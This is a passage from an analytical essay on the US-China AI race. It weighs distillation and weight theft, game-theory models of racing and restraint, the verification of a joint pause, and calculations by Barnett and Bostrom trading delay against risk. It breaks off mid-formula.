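Calculations based on compute treat all of China's progress as its own work. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates "homegrown" capabilities, which come from Chinese chips, researchers and data, from capabilities that China gets from America. It argues that the gap that matters is the one that would exist if America slowed down.

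China gets some of its AI capability through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that can query an American model can train its own to give similar answers without repeating the research behind them. Tokenfeed's *Anthropic warns Washington* reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through fake accounts, with more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The resulting model is usually an imperfect copy, and it comes after the original.

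Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model immediately. Parrack says that frontier companies are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state, and calls an American lead that China could copy overnight "functionally illusory". Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, gives the example of Hacktron, a security start-up that broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts. Getting into an employee's account is not the same as copying a frontier model, but a foreign intelligence service would have more people and more patience than a start-up.

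Chip smuggling lets Chinese companies run more experiments and serve more customers, but it doesn't give them any American research.

These leaks support the case for racing in one way, because if China can copy what America already has, an American pause gives it time to do so. If a company stops training in March and leaves its best model open to distillation, a rival may catch up by September. Theft would be worse, because a stolen model would wipe out the lead that America had meant to use for safety work.

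But the same leaks weaken the case for racing, because American advances reach China a few months later. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would therefore slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. How much this helps depends on how much of China's progress comes from America. Suppose half of it does. If American companies stopped for six months and that half of China's progress stopped too, China would make three months' worth of progress in that time instead of six.

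During a slowdown, Chinese companies could go on learning from existing American models until they caught up, so China would close the gap fastest at the start. American companies could limit this learning by releasing less, and *America First* points out that holding back public releases need not slow a company's internal research much. But their customers would have to wait for new models, and some might switch to rival models.

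America would lose the most from a slowdown if China depended little on it. Racing would also do the most good in that case, because the lead it built would be real. If China depends heavily on American models, America loses less by slowing down but also gains less by racing. Several American officials have complained that Chinese companies rely on American models. Accelerationists who make the same complaint are giving a reason to think that China could not easily pull ahead alone.

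Theft doesn't fit this pattern, since weak security can end a lead at any speed. Harjas concludes that companies should not push the frontier at all until they can stop a state from stealing their systems. Parrack concludes, more mildly, that pacing gives them time to improve their security. Pacing helps only if they use the time that way, and they could also improve security without slowing down, by spending more on it. The argument is strongest for the most capable systems. A stolen chatbot would help China somewhat, but a stolen system that could do AI research might be worth more than the months America had gained by hurrying to build it.

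Slowing American research would do nothing to reduce chip smuggling, which only better enforcement can curb. Anthropic makes a similar point with two scenarios for 2028, in which America keeps or loses its lead depending on whether the US government tightens export controls and disrupts distillation. Anthropic would gain commercially from a crackdown on companies that copy its models this way, but its account fits the evidence on chips.

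### Do weaker rules make a country safer?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, attacks the premise more broadly. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight could. He accepts the goal of national security but argues that deregulation achieves it only if leads last, rules seriously slow innovation, and speed makes a country safer overall. He rejects all three assumptions.

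Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index for 2025 as evidence that leads do not last. It found that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. These percentages are differences in test scores, which are a poor measure of how many months China needed to catch up. They also come from an unusually good moment for China. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared. Extending Abiri's trend would have suggested that the American lead would vanish in 2025, but at the end of 2026 it is still several months long.

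Even so, he is right that the lead has not lasted in the sense the race argument needs. Each American model keeps its advantage for a matter of months, and America stays ahead by producing another. Lawfare adds that even before computers, a weapon invented in one country spread quickly to others that could build it. The ability to build still matters, however. Abiri treats AI as software, which is easy to copy, but running it for millions of users takes chips, and the American lead in chips is much harder to overcome. A believer in an intelligence explosion would also say that the past is a poor guide, because no earlier technology did its own research.

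Abiri's case that rules don't slow innovation rests largely on evidence from other industries. He cites Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde, who argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovations that cover the cost of compliance. He also cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which concluded that environmental rules usually have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. His own example is the car industry, where he says environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD".

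These findings are good evidence against Vance's warning that regulation could kill the AI industry, but they don't apply well to a race measured in months. A car maker can absorb a two-month delay in a model it will sell for years, but two months is the whole American lead on the lowest estimate. Emission standards also created a market for cleaner cars, while making a company wait for test results doesn't by itself create demand for anything. And a cap on research compute is meant to slow research. Abiri's evidence therefore supports rules on disclosure, testing or liability better than it supports pacing, and pacing's effect on the American lead has to be judged from estimates like Parrack's.

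Abiri considers whether speed makes a country safer. He expects deregulation to worsen cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation in the near term, spread the ability to make biological weapons in the medium term, and encourage countries to deploy systems they can't control in the long term. Much of this was prediction in 2025, but there is now better evidence for the part about cyberattacks. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received.

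That experiment supports Abiri's claim that dangerous abilities spread fast, but it also shows the limit of his remedy. GLM-5.3 is Chinese and anyone can download it, so an American rule on testing or disclosure wouldn't have kept it from criminals. American policy can influence the warning time, though. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as advance notice of when an ability will be available without safeguards. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, a hospital or a bank has about that long to prepare for whatever the best American model can do today. If the frontier moves faster, they have more to prepare for in the same few months. Slowing it would help, provided that Chinese developers also slowed down or depend on American models for much of their progress.

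## Whether racing makes everyone less safe

China may speed up or slow down in response to what America does, but estimates of how much of its lead America can spare mostly treat China's effort as fixed. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when two rivals will race even though both would be safer if neither did.

### When restraint pays

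Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing but begin by putting the case for it in its own terms. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Two countries each decide whether to race towards it, and each gets a score that depends on both decisions:

| Your country's score | The rival holds back | The rival races |
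|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4 | 2 |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, you score 4 by racing instead of 3, because you win. If the rival races, you score 2 by racing instead of 0, because you avoid defeat. So racing is better whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both countries race and score 2, when both would have scored 3 by holding back.

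Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change three of the numbers, each to reflect a belief about AI:

- If a race makes catastrophe much more likely, the score when both race falls from 2 to 1. Racing is still the better choice in every case.
- If winning would not let a country dominate the others, the score for racing alone falls from 4 to 3. They doubt that it would, because a winner might need to be many steps ahead, and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres.
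- If cooperation brings benefits of its own, such as joint safety research and less risk of war, the score when both hold back rises from 3 to 5.

The result is a stag hunt, which takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or chase hares alone:

| Your country's score | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 5 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 1 |

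Each side now does best to hold back if its rival does, but still does best to race if its rival races. The outcome therefore depends on whether each trusts the other to hold back. If p is the probability that the rival will hold back, holding back earns 5p on average and racing earns 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so holding back is better when p is more than a third.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the scores matters, so the one-third figure is not an estimate of anything. But the result depends heavily on their last change. After the first two changes alone, racing never does worse than holding back, and a cautious government would still race. If cooperation raised the score only from 3 to 3.1, the game would technically be a stag hunt, but a government would have to be 91% sure that its rival would hold back too before it held back itself. People who want restraint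 therefore need to show that cooperation would bring large benefits, and that the two countries would cooperate rather than just go slower.

If a country believed that a race between two countries was so likely to cause human extinction that losing would be better, it should hold back whatever its rival did, and it would not need to trust the rival to do the same. Few governments believe this. A rival racing alone might also cause extinction, so one country's restraint removes only the danger that its own racing would have added.

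The two governments may also disagree about which game they are playing. Trump has called the danger a hoax, and for someone who believes that, the original prisoner's dilemma describes the race roughly correctly. Xi Jinping might prefer mutual restraint but still race because he expects Trump to race.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model how risk affects a race between two firms that can change speed at any time while knowledge of AI safety advances steadily. When the better firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, both firms race. If the risk is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable, much as in a stag hunt. If the risk is high, perpetual racing is no longer stable, and the firms restrain themselves out of self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might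 also apply to the United States and China.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that fear of being beaten makes both sides race, however large the catastrophe would be. A catastrophe that hits everyone hurts a country equally whether it or its rival causes it, so it doesn't affect whether the country prefers to go first or second. The two models differ on what restraint achieves. A country's caution may save both sides if its rival will stop when it does, but it saves nobody if the rival will build the dangerous system anyway.

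### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, which predicts how many precautions the winner will take. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, since precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and a disaster follows with probability 1 minus that team's safety.

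If your rival does no safety work and your capability is 0.3 higher, you can choose a safety level of just under 0.3 and still win, which leaves about a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8, you can choose a safety level of almost 0.8, and the chance falls to about 20%. If complete safety would take ten months of extra work, the first lead is equivalent to three months and the second to eight.

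The model also includes enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The example above assumes enmity of 1. At 0.5, the same lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. To overtake the leader, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of a success worth 1 to it. If it lets the leader win, there is a 60% chance of a success worth half as much to it, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

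The following table uses the model's formulas for teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 2. It gives the probability of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

More teams usually make disaster more likely, although the effect can reverse when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning the race. Reducing enmity between teams never raises the risk. Disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because they then set their precautions for an average race, whereas a leader that sees a rival just behind it cuts precautions to stay in front.

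Both sides can use these results. Aschenbrenner's case for racing was that a healthy lead gives America "room to maneuver", and in the model a larger lead does allow more safety. His opponents can point out that the danger comes from closely matched rivals who hate losing to each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing that danger by building trust and merging projects.

But the model assigns capabilities at random, so it doesn't cover what happens when a country tries to increase its lead. If America speeds up and China doesn't, the lead grows, but if China matches the effort, the lead stays the same and both countries reach dangerous systems sooner. The effort might also increase enmity. Suppose America starts with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, and a declared race raises enmity to 1. The chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%, and America would have to double its lead to get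 back to 40%.

Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their best systems, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. This supports letting inspectors into laboratories, although Armstrong's finding that teams are safer when they don't know how close the race is seems to count against it. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting to each other. Rivals need to know each other's positions to call off a race together, but that knowledge makes the race more dangerous if nobody can call it off.

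### Defeat, war and loss of control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race exposes the United States to three dangers: China might overtake it, the rivalry might lead to war, and humans might lose control of AI.

The danger of losing is the weakest of these arguments against racing. At most one country can win, and it might not be America, but America could also lose by holding back. The argument works only if China isn't racing yet and would start because America did.

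The risk of war is a more serious objection. A race would speed up military AI and leave commanders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might let machines decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. AI capability is also hard to measure, so two countries might both expect to win a war. And if one of them seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, the other might attack first.

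Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that last possibility. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over a data centre. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Taiwan is another worry because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

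This danger could exist even if AI were easy to control, because it requires only that governments believe a lead in AI could be decisive. That belief is the first premise of the China argument. The more firmly American officials insist that the winner will dominate everyone else, the more reason they give China to stop America from winning.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed using that fear to keep the peace. Under their plan, "mutually assured AI malfunction", each power would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence, by hacking if possible and with missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but they see two problems. If laboratories became very good at stopping hackers, missiles would be the only threat left. And bombing data centres doesn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, which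 would eventually let a country do the same work without a big data centre.

Loss of control over AI would hurt the winner of a race as much as the loser. In a race, developers have less time for alignment and more reason to move staff and chips away from it. Secrecy makes public debate and joint research harder. The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone, because one badly aligned superintelligence could be enough for humans to lose control. Rendall and colleagues don't claim this is certain. They quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat at all.

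They also question Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and then offer China a safety agreement. America would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, then either pressure China into accepting its terms or disarm China without unacceptable harm. An American monopoly on superintelligence might also help a would-be dictator at home. These are good objections to the plan, but America would also face dangers if it held back alone.

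*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), finds that some American safety rules could lower the chance of an American catastrophe but raise the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world. One such rule is a ceiling on the risk a developer may run each month. It would slow America mainly late in the race, when AI is most powerful, and a racing China could then catch up and have very capable systems of its own. The result comes from an illustrative scenario, not a forecast. It supports accelerationists if China will race regardless, but makes an agreement more valuable if China can be persuaded not to race.

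### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, doubts that China is in the race. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He finds no support for it in China's public statements, investment or use of resources. Some people who tell the story probably believe it, but technology companies that want lighter regulation also have an interest in spreading it.

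Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments had invested relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many frontier models were open-weight. That was in 2025, but Moonshot still publishes the weights of its best model. A government that expected the best AI to decide the balance of power would hardly let its companies give it away. (It might do so to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, as Leavy fears, but that is a contest for customers and influence, not a dash for superintelligence.)

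However, Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence, and cite a report that its chief executive had made AGI the company's main objective. A company's ambition does not establish national policy, but the Chinese state could adopt it. Aschenbrenner warned about what would happen "if and when the CCP mobilizes", which is compatible with everything Ó hÉigeartaigh says about the present. A secret programme would also leave few traces in speeches or published budgets.

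In a Fortune article, *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (2026), Chris Hyams calls the China argument "a self-serving con". Hyams is a former chief executive of the job site Indeed and sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI rules. He points out that the administration warning about China also reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to it. He says China has some of the tightest AI controls in the world, including rules to protect children and a ban on deepfakes.

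The chip sales do suggest that Washington isn't racing single-mindedly either. But China's rules on children and deepfakes are weak evidence of whether it would slow down, because a country can restrict how people use AI while making it more capable as fast as possible. Hyams gives a more relevant example. Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, argued in September that AI threatened Communist Party rule and called for more control. If the party fears for its power, it has a selfish reason to want AI it can control.

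On this evidence, Chinese companies are competing hard at the frontier, but the state has not committed its resources to a single effort to build superintelligence. That makes a stag hunt more plausible than most accelerationists assume, and it means that American talk of a race could help to start one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives the example of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Although AlphaGo was a company's project, Chinese military researchers linked DeepMind's abilities to those of the United States more broadly. They are likely to make the same connection when an American president says that whoever wins AI wins.

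### Beijing's reply and the September summit

China's first official response to Amodei's call for a slower pace was hostile. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The state-backed Global Times went further in an editorial, which called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to curb China's AI development (The Straits Times, 2026, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*).

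As Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei's essay called for more than a slowdown. It also urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Guo's reply attacked confrontation and called on all parties to work together. It did not reject a joint slowdown, which nobody had formally offered, though accelerationists could take it as proof that China won't slow down.

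China has a reason to dislike a freeze that keeps the chip controls in place. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's tables, both countries gain equally from mutual restraint, but a freeze that left America ahead would be worth less to China. If China scored that freeze at 2 and racing alone at 3, it would race even if it fully trusted America to comply. But if China expected the gap to widen without a freeze, it might welcome one. Relaxing the chip controls would make a freeze more attractive to China, but America would give up what many Americans see as their best protection if China cheated.

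Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, their second summit of the year. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's term. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) says the meeting began a bilateral dialogue on AI but left technology competition and Taiwan unresolved.

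The two leaders were far apart on regulation. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump said he intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". A channel for incidents could reduce the danger of war by stopping one side from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit how fast either country may develop AI. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but didn't sign their first treaty limiting strategic missiles until 1972, and on most forecasts of AI progress, a nine-year wait for an agreement on restraint would be too long.

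### What a joint slowdown would have to verify

A promise to slow down gives little assurance if each side can break it in secret. Two firms may each want to stop racing only if the other does. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) shows that when such firms can't monitor each other well, their race can become a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

The AI Futures Project has a detailed proposal for avoiding this, called Plan A, which Gan uses as his test case. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of the best human experts, and start again in 2040. They would have to check several things:

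- how many AI chips each country has, which each would declare and inspectors would count
- what the chips are doing, which inspectors would check by auditing data centres
- whether anyone is training large models elsewhere, since the plan allows training only in audited data centres
- what researchers are discovering, because a better algorithm can replace a great many chips.

Counting chips is the easiest of these, because frontier training still takes very large data centres, which are hard to hide. Tracking discoveries is the hardest, because an idea leaves no physical trace. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, at which point counting chips would no longer be enough.

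Inspectors only have to catch cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Gan calculates how early that is, using a scenario in which China starts six months behind. If America stopped alone, China would need twelve months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from American advances, and that help fades as the gap closes. In a joint pause, America would likewise have about a year to respond if China secretly started again.

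That year gets shorter during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's scenario computing power doubles every six months, and after two years a secret Chinese programme could catch up in less than six months. Inspections would then have to be more frequent and more thorough, until they cost more than the agreement was worth to one of the countries. With his baseline numbers, that happens after almost 19 months. Changing the terms changes the date:

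| Terms of the pause | How long cooperation remains worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do matching safety research, and verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not worthwhile from the start |

These figures rest on assumed costs and benefits, and all fall far short of Plan A's five years. But growing computing power limits how long an agreement can last, so one that also restricted new chips should last longer. That restriction would be a natural addition because chips are what inspectors can count most easily. A shorter pause would be easier still, since twelve months is within Gan's baseline and a few months is well within it.

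Chip controls are awkward in negotiations because Beijing resents them, but his model also shows that they would help make an agreement with Beijing enforceable. If China had as much computing power as America but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of twelve, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Gan probably underestimates the downsides of inspection, because he counts only the resources it uses. An inspector who learns enough to confirm that a laboratory is keeping its promise may also learn how to copy its work or where to attack it. Gan cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this risk is why arms control is rare. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want more work on checks that confirm compliance while revealing as little as possible. They admit that there are also few concrete proposals for punishing violations,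 although severe economic sanctions would be a starting point.

Verifying a pause in AI development would be difficult but not impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union managed to limit their strategic weapons while each was preparing for war with the other. But the United States and China have not agreed on what to count or who would count it, and a five-year pause would be far harder for inspectors to verify than a short one.

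Some cooperation needs no inspectors. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet bomb that was stolen or went off by accident would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing alignment research for the same reason. This would slow America only a little, and an accelerationist who wants safe AI should find it easy to accept. But some techniques for making a model obey its developers also make it a better product or a better weapon, so the two governments would have to decide which ones they could safely share.

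## The case that the benefits outweigh the risks

During any slowdown, even one that both governments could verify, people would die of diseases that a more advanced AI might have cured. Accelerationists who make this argument want those deaths counted among the harms of caution.

### Deaths that faster AI might prevent

Andreessen makes the argument most bluntly. His manifesto calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder, and lists causes "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire" (quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*). He is right that delay can kill. If a drug that would save 100,000 people a year arrives a year late, 100,000 people die who could have lived. But he counts only the deaths that delay would cause, and Fortune (2023) asked in reply about the lives that AI might end. Andreessen can ignore those because he thinks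 it a category error to expect AI to turn on people. Anyone who sees even a small chance of that has to weigh the deaths AI might cause against the deaths it might prevent.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who co-founded an AI start-up, compares the benefits of AI with its risks and concludes that development should go faster. He expects AI to bring better medicine and much higher incomes to billions of people alive today. He would accept a year's delay if it cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a decade's delay that cut it by one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people would die during that decade whom faster medical progress might have saved. At today's death rate, the figure is about 620 million. He favours speed because he thinks that the danger is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it.

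Barnett also argues that the benefits and the dangers come from the same abilities. In one well-known story of extinction, an AI system invents molecular machines more sophisticated than living cells. A system that could do that could probably also cure ageing, so it is inconsistent to take the catastrophe seriously and dismiss the cure as science fiction. This is a good reason to consider both outcomes, but it doesn't make them equally likely. People would still have to get the system to work on the cure, which is the alignment problem.

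### People alive now and people who might live later

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make superintelligence a serious subject, once gave the best-known argument for putting safety far ahead of speed. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with a point that seems to favor speed. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support 10²³ human beings, so more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second we delay settling it.

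But extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a delay would prevent only the first of them. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay people could cause would last for years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, starting it 10 million years late loses 1% of it, which is as bad as a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of losing everything. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that standard, Barnett's decade of delay for one percentage point would be well worth it.

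Barnett's first objection is that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over a billion years, when experts can't agree on what a housing rule will do over twenty. He points out that no government would go to war because somebody had calculated that the benefits would arrive in the distant future. He thinks people who want a delay have to show that it would permanently change the far future, rather than just postpone a world run by AI. This is sensible about most policies, but extinction would very predictably leave no people afterwards. Whether a delay would prevent extinction is hard to predict. Barnett's objection is therefore a reason to doubt estimates of how much a delay helps, but it doesn't reduce the value of survival.

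Barnett's second objection is that AI differs from an asteroid. An asteroid could permanently end intelligent life on Earth, but an AI that killed everyone would survive, and might build its own civilisation and spread through the galaxy. He agrees that this would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but thinks it should be weighed against the billions whom AI could help, without counting 10²³ future lives as further losses.

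This depends on what the AI civilisation would be like. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth. A galaxy full of machines that felt nothing would fit that description. Barnett expects advanced AI systems to be conscious and to share many human concepts. If he is wrong, the loss would be astronomical after all. Many people also want their own descendants to have a future, and wouldn't regard a machine civilisation as a substitute.

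A government doesn't have to settle this to decide how much to spend on safety. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that the argument from future generations would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from people alive today to reduce the risk, which no democracy would accept. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should have great weight in decisions now. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

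### Superintelligence as risky surgery

The accelerationist case is strongest if only people now alive count morally. Bostrom said in 2003 that someone with this "person-affecting" view would have to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the new technology arrived. Bostrom (2026) works out that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. Suppose that it gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be around 1,400 years, against about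 40 remaining years for the average person today. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%.

That number depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%. The number also depends on valuing a year of life in the 31st century as much as next year. At one of the discount rates Bostrom considers, each year of life counts for 3% less than the one before it. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 years at present value and the 40 years about 18, so the limit is 44%. These are still enormous risks. Bostrom offers the calculation as a first step, before he considers waiting, and draws no policy from it.

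The calculation compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it, but hardly anyone proposes ruling it out forever. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, seem to favour building it eventually. Including the option of waiting changes the answer a great deal. Some people would die during a delay, but everyone else would get the same benefits later and perhaps more safely.

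### What a year's delay costs

An example shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of the launch to be worthwhile. Suppose a successful launch would save everyone from disease and ageing, a failed one would kill everyone, and the chance of failure today is 10%. About 62 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, die each year.

- If developers launch now, 90% of the people alive today can expect to survive.
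- If developers wait a year and this cuts the risk by d, 99.25% of people live to see the launch and each of them survives it with probability 0.90 + d.

Waiting saves more people if

0.9925 × (0.90 + d) > 0.90,

so d must be more than about 0.7 percentage points. A year's delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from 10% to less than 9.3%. A month's delay has to lower it by only about 0.06 points, but a decade's delay has to lower it by about 7. Barnett's two cases fall on either side of the line: ten points for one year is far more than enough, and one point for ten years is far too little.

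The example leaves out several things that would lower the bar. It gives no weight to future generations, and any weight would make survival more valuable. It also ignores the extra year of life people would have before a failed launch. That year hardly matters next to 1,400 years, but it matters more if AI would lengthen lives by only a decade or two.

Other omitted factors would raise the level of risk worth accepting. A successful launch might make people richer and happier as well as healthier, and might protect them from pandemics and wars. Everyday life might also become more dangerous during the wait if criminals and armies were using AI systems nearly as powerful as the one developers were holding back.

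The example also assumes that cures reach everyone on launch day, that nobody else launches a more dangerous system in the meantime, and that AI either kills everyone or harms no one. Above all, it doesn't show how much a year of delay would reduce the risk, which depends on what researchers could do with the time.

Bostrom's threshold is higher because he assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, the constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years of life. At that rate, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by about 2.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. But the actual death rate is less than a third of 2.5%, because so many people alive today are young. For a short delay, the actual rate is more appropriate, so his model overstates the harm of waiting. For a delay of several decades, 2.5% is more reasonable, since today's young people would be old by then.

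### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model repeats this comparison at every moment. Safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, and developers should wait until further progress no longer makes up for the deaths. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after it and r the rate at which the risk falls, his formula implies that they should launch once the risk is below

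(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The first three columns of results below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last follows from the formula:

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |
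| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1% |

The formula gives the longest waits when safety work is fairly slow. If the work is fast, developers soon finish, and if it achieves almost nothing, there is little point in waiting. But slow progress also means launching at a higher risk. When the risk falls by only 5% a year, the best launch date under the formula carries a 32% chance that everyone dies.

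These figures again depend on the assumed death rate. With the actual rate of 0.75%, the 19% in the first row would be about 6%, although it would rise over a long wait as today's population aged. Adding the 3% discount rate also favours waiting. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, adding the discount rate changes the best plan from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

In a more detailed version, safety work goes fastest just after developers have built the system, because they can then test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore recommends that developers hurry to build superintelligence, then usually pause for months or a few years before putting it to full use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Accelerationists can draw support from the advice to hurry, but the pause would deliberately slow deployment.

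Like Aschenbrenner's plan, this requires people who have been racing to stop when they are closest to their goal. Bostrom thinks the least risky kind of pause is one in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because it ends by itself when a rival catches up. He worries that a government moratorium would become permanent, or would exempt the military and push the work there. But he observes that today's leads last only a few months, so his preferred pause might be too short to produce the safety gains he expects from it.

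### How much risk a richer world is worth

Bostrom's argument is mostly about living longer. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much risk people should accept for the sake of economic growth as well. In the model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a person who consumes an amount c in a year gets this much well-being, or utility, from it:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

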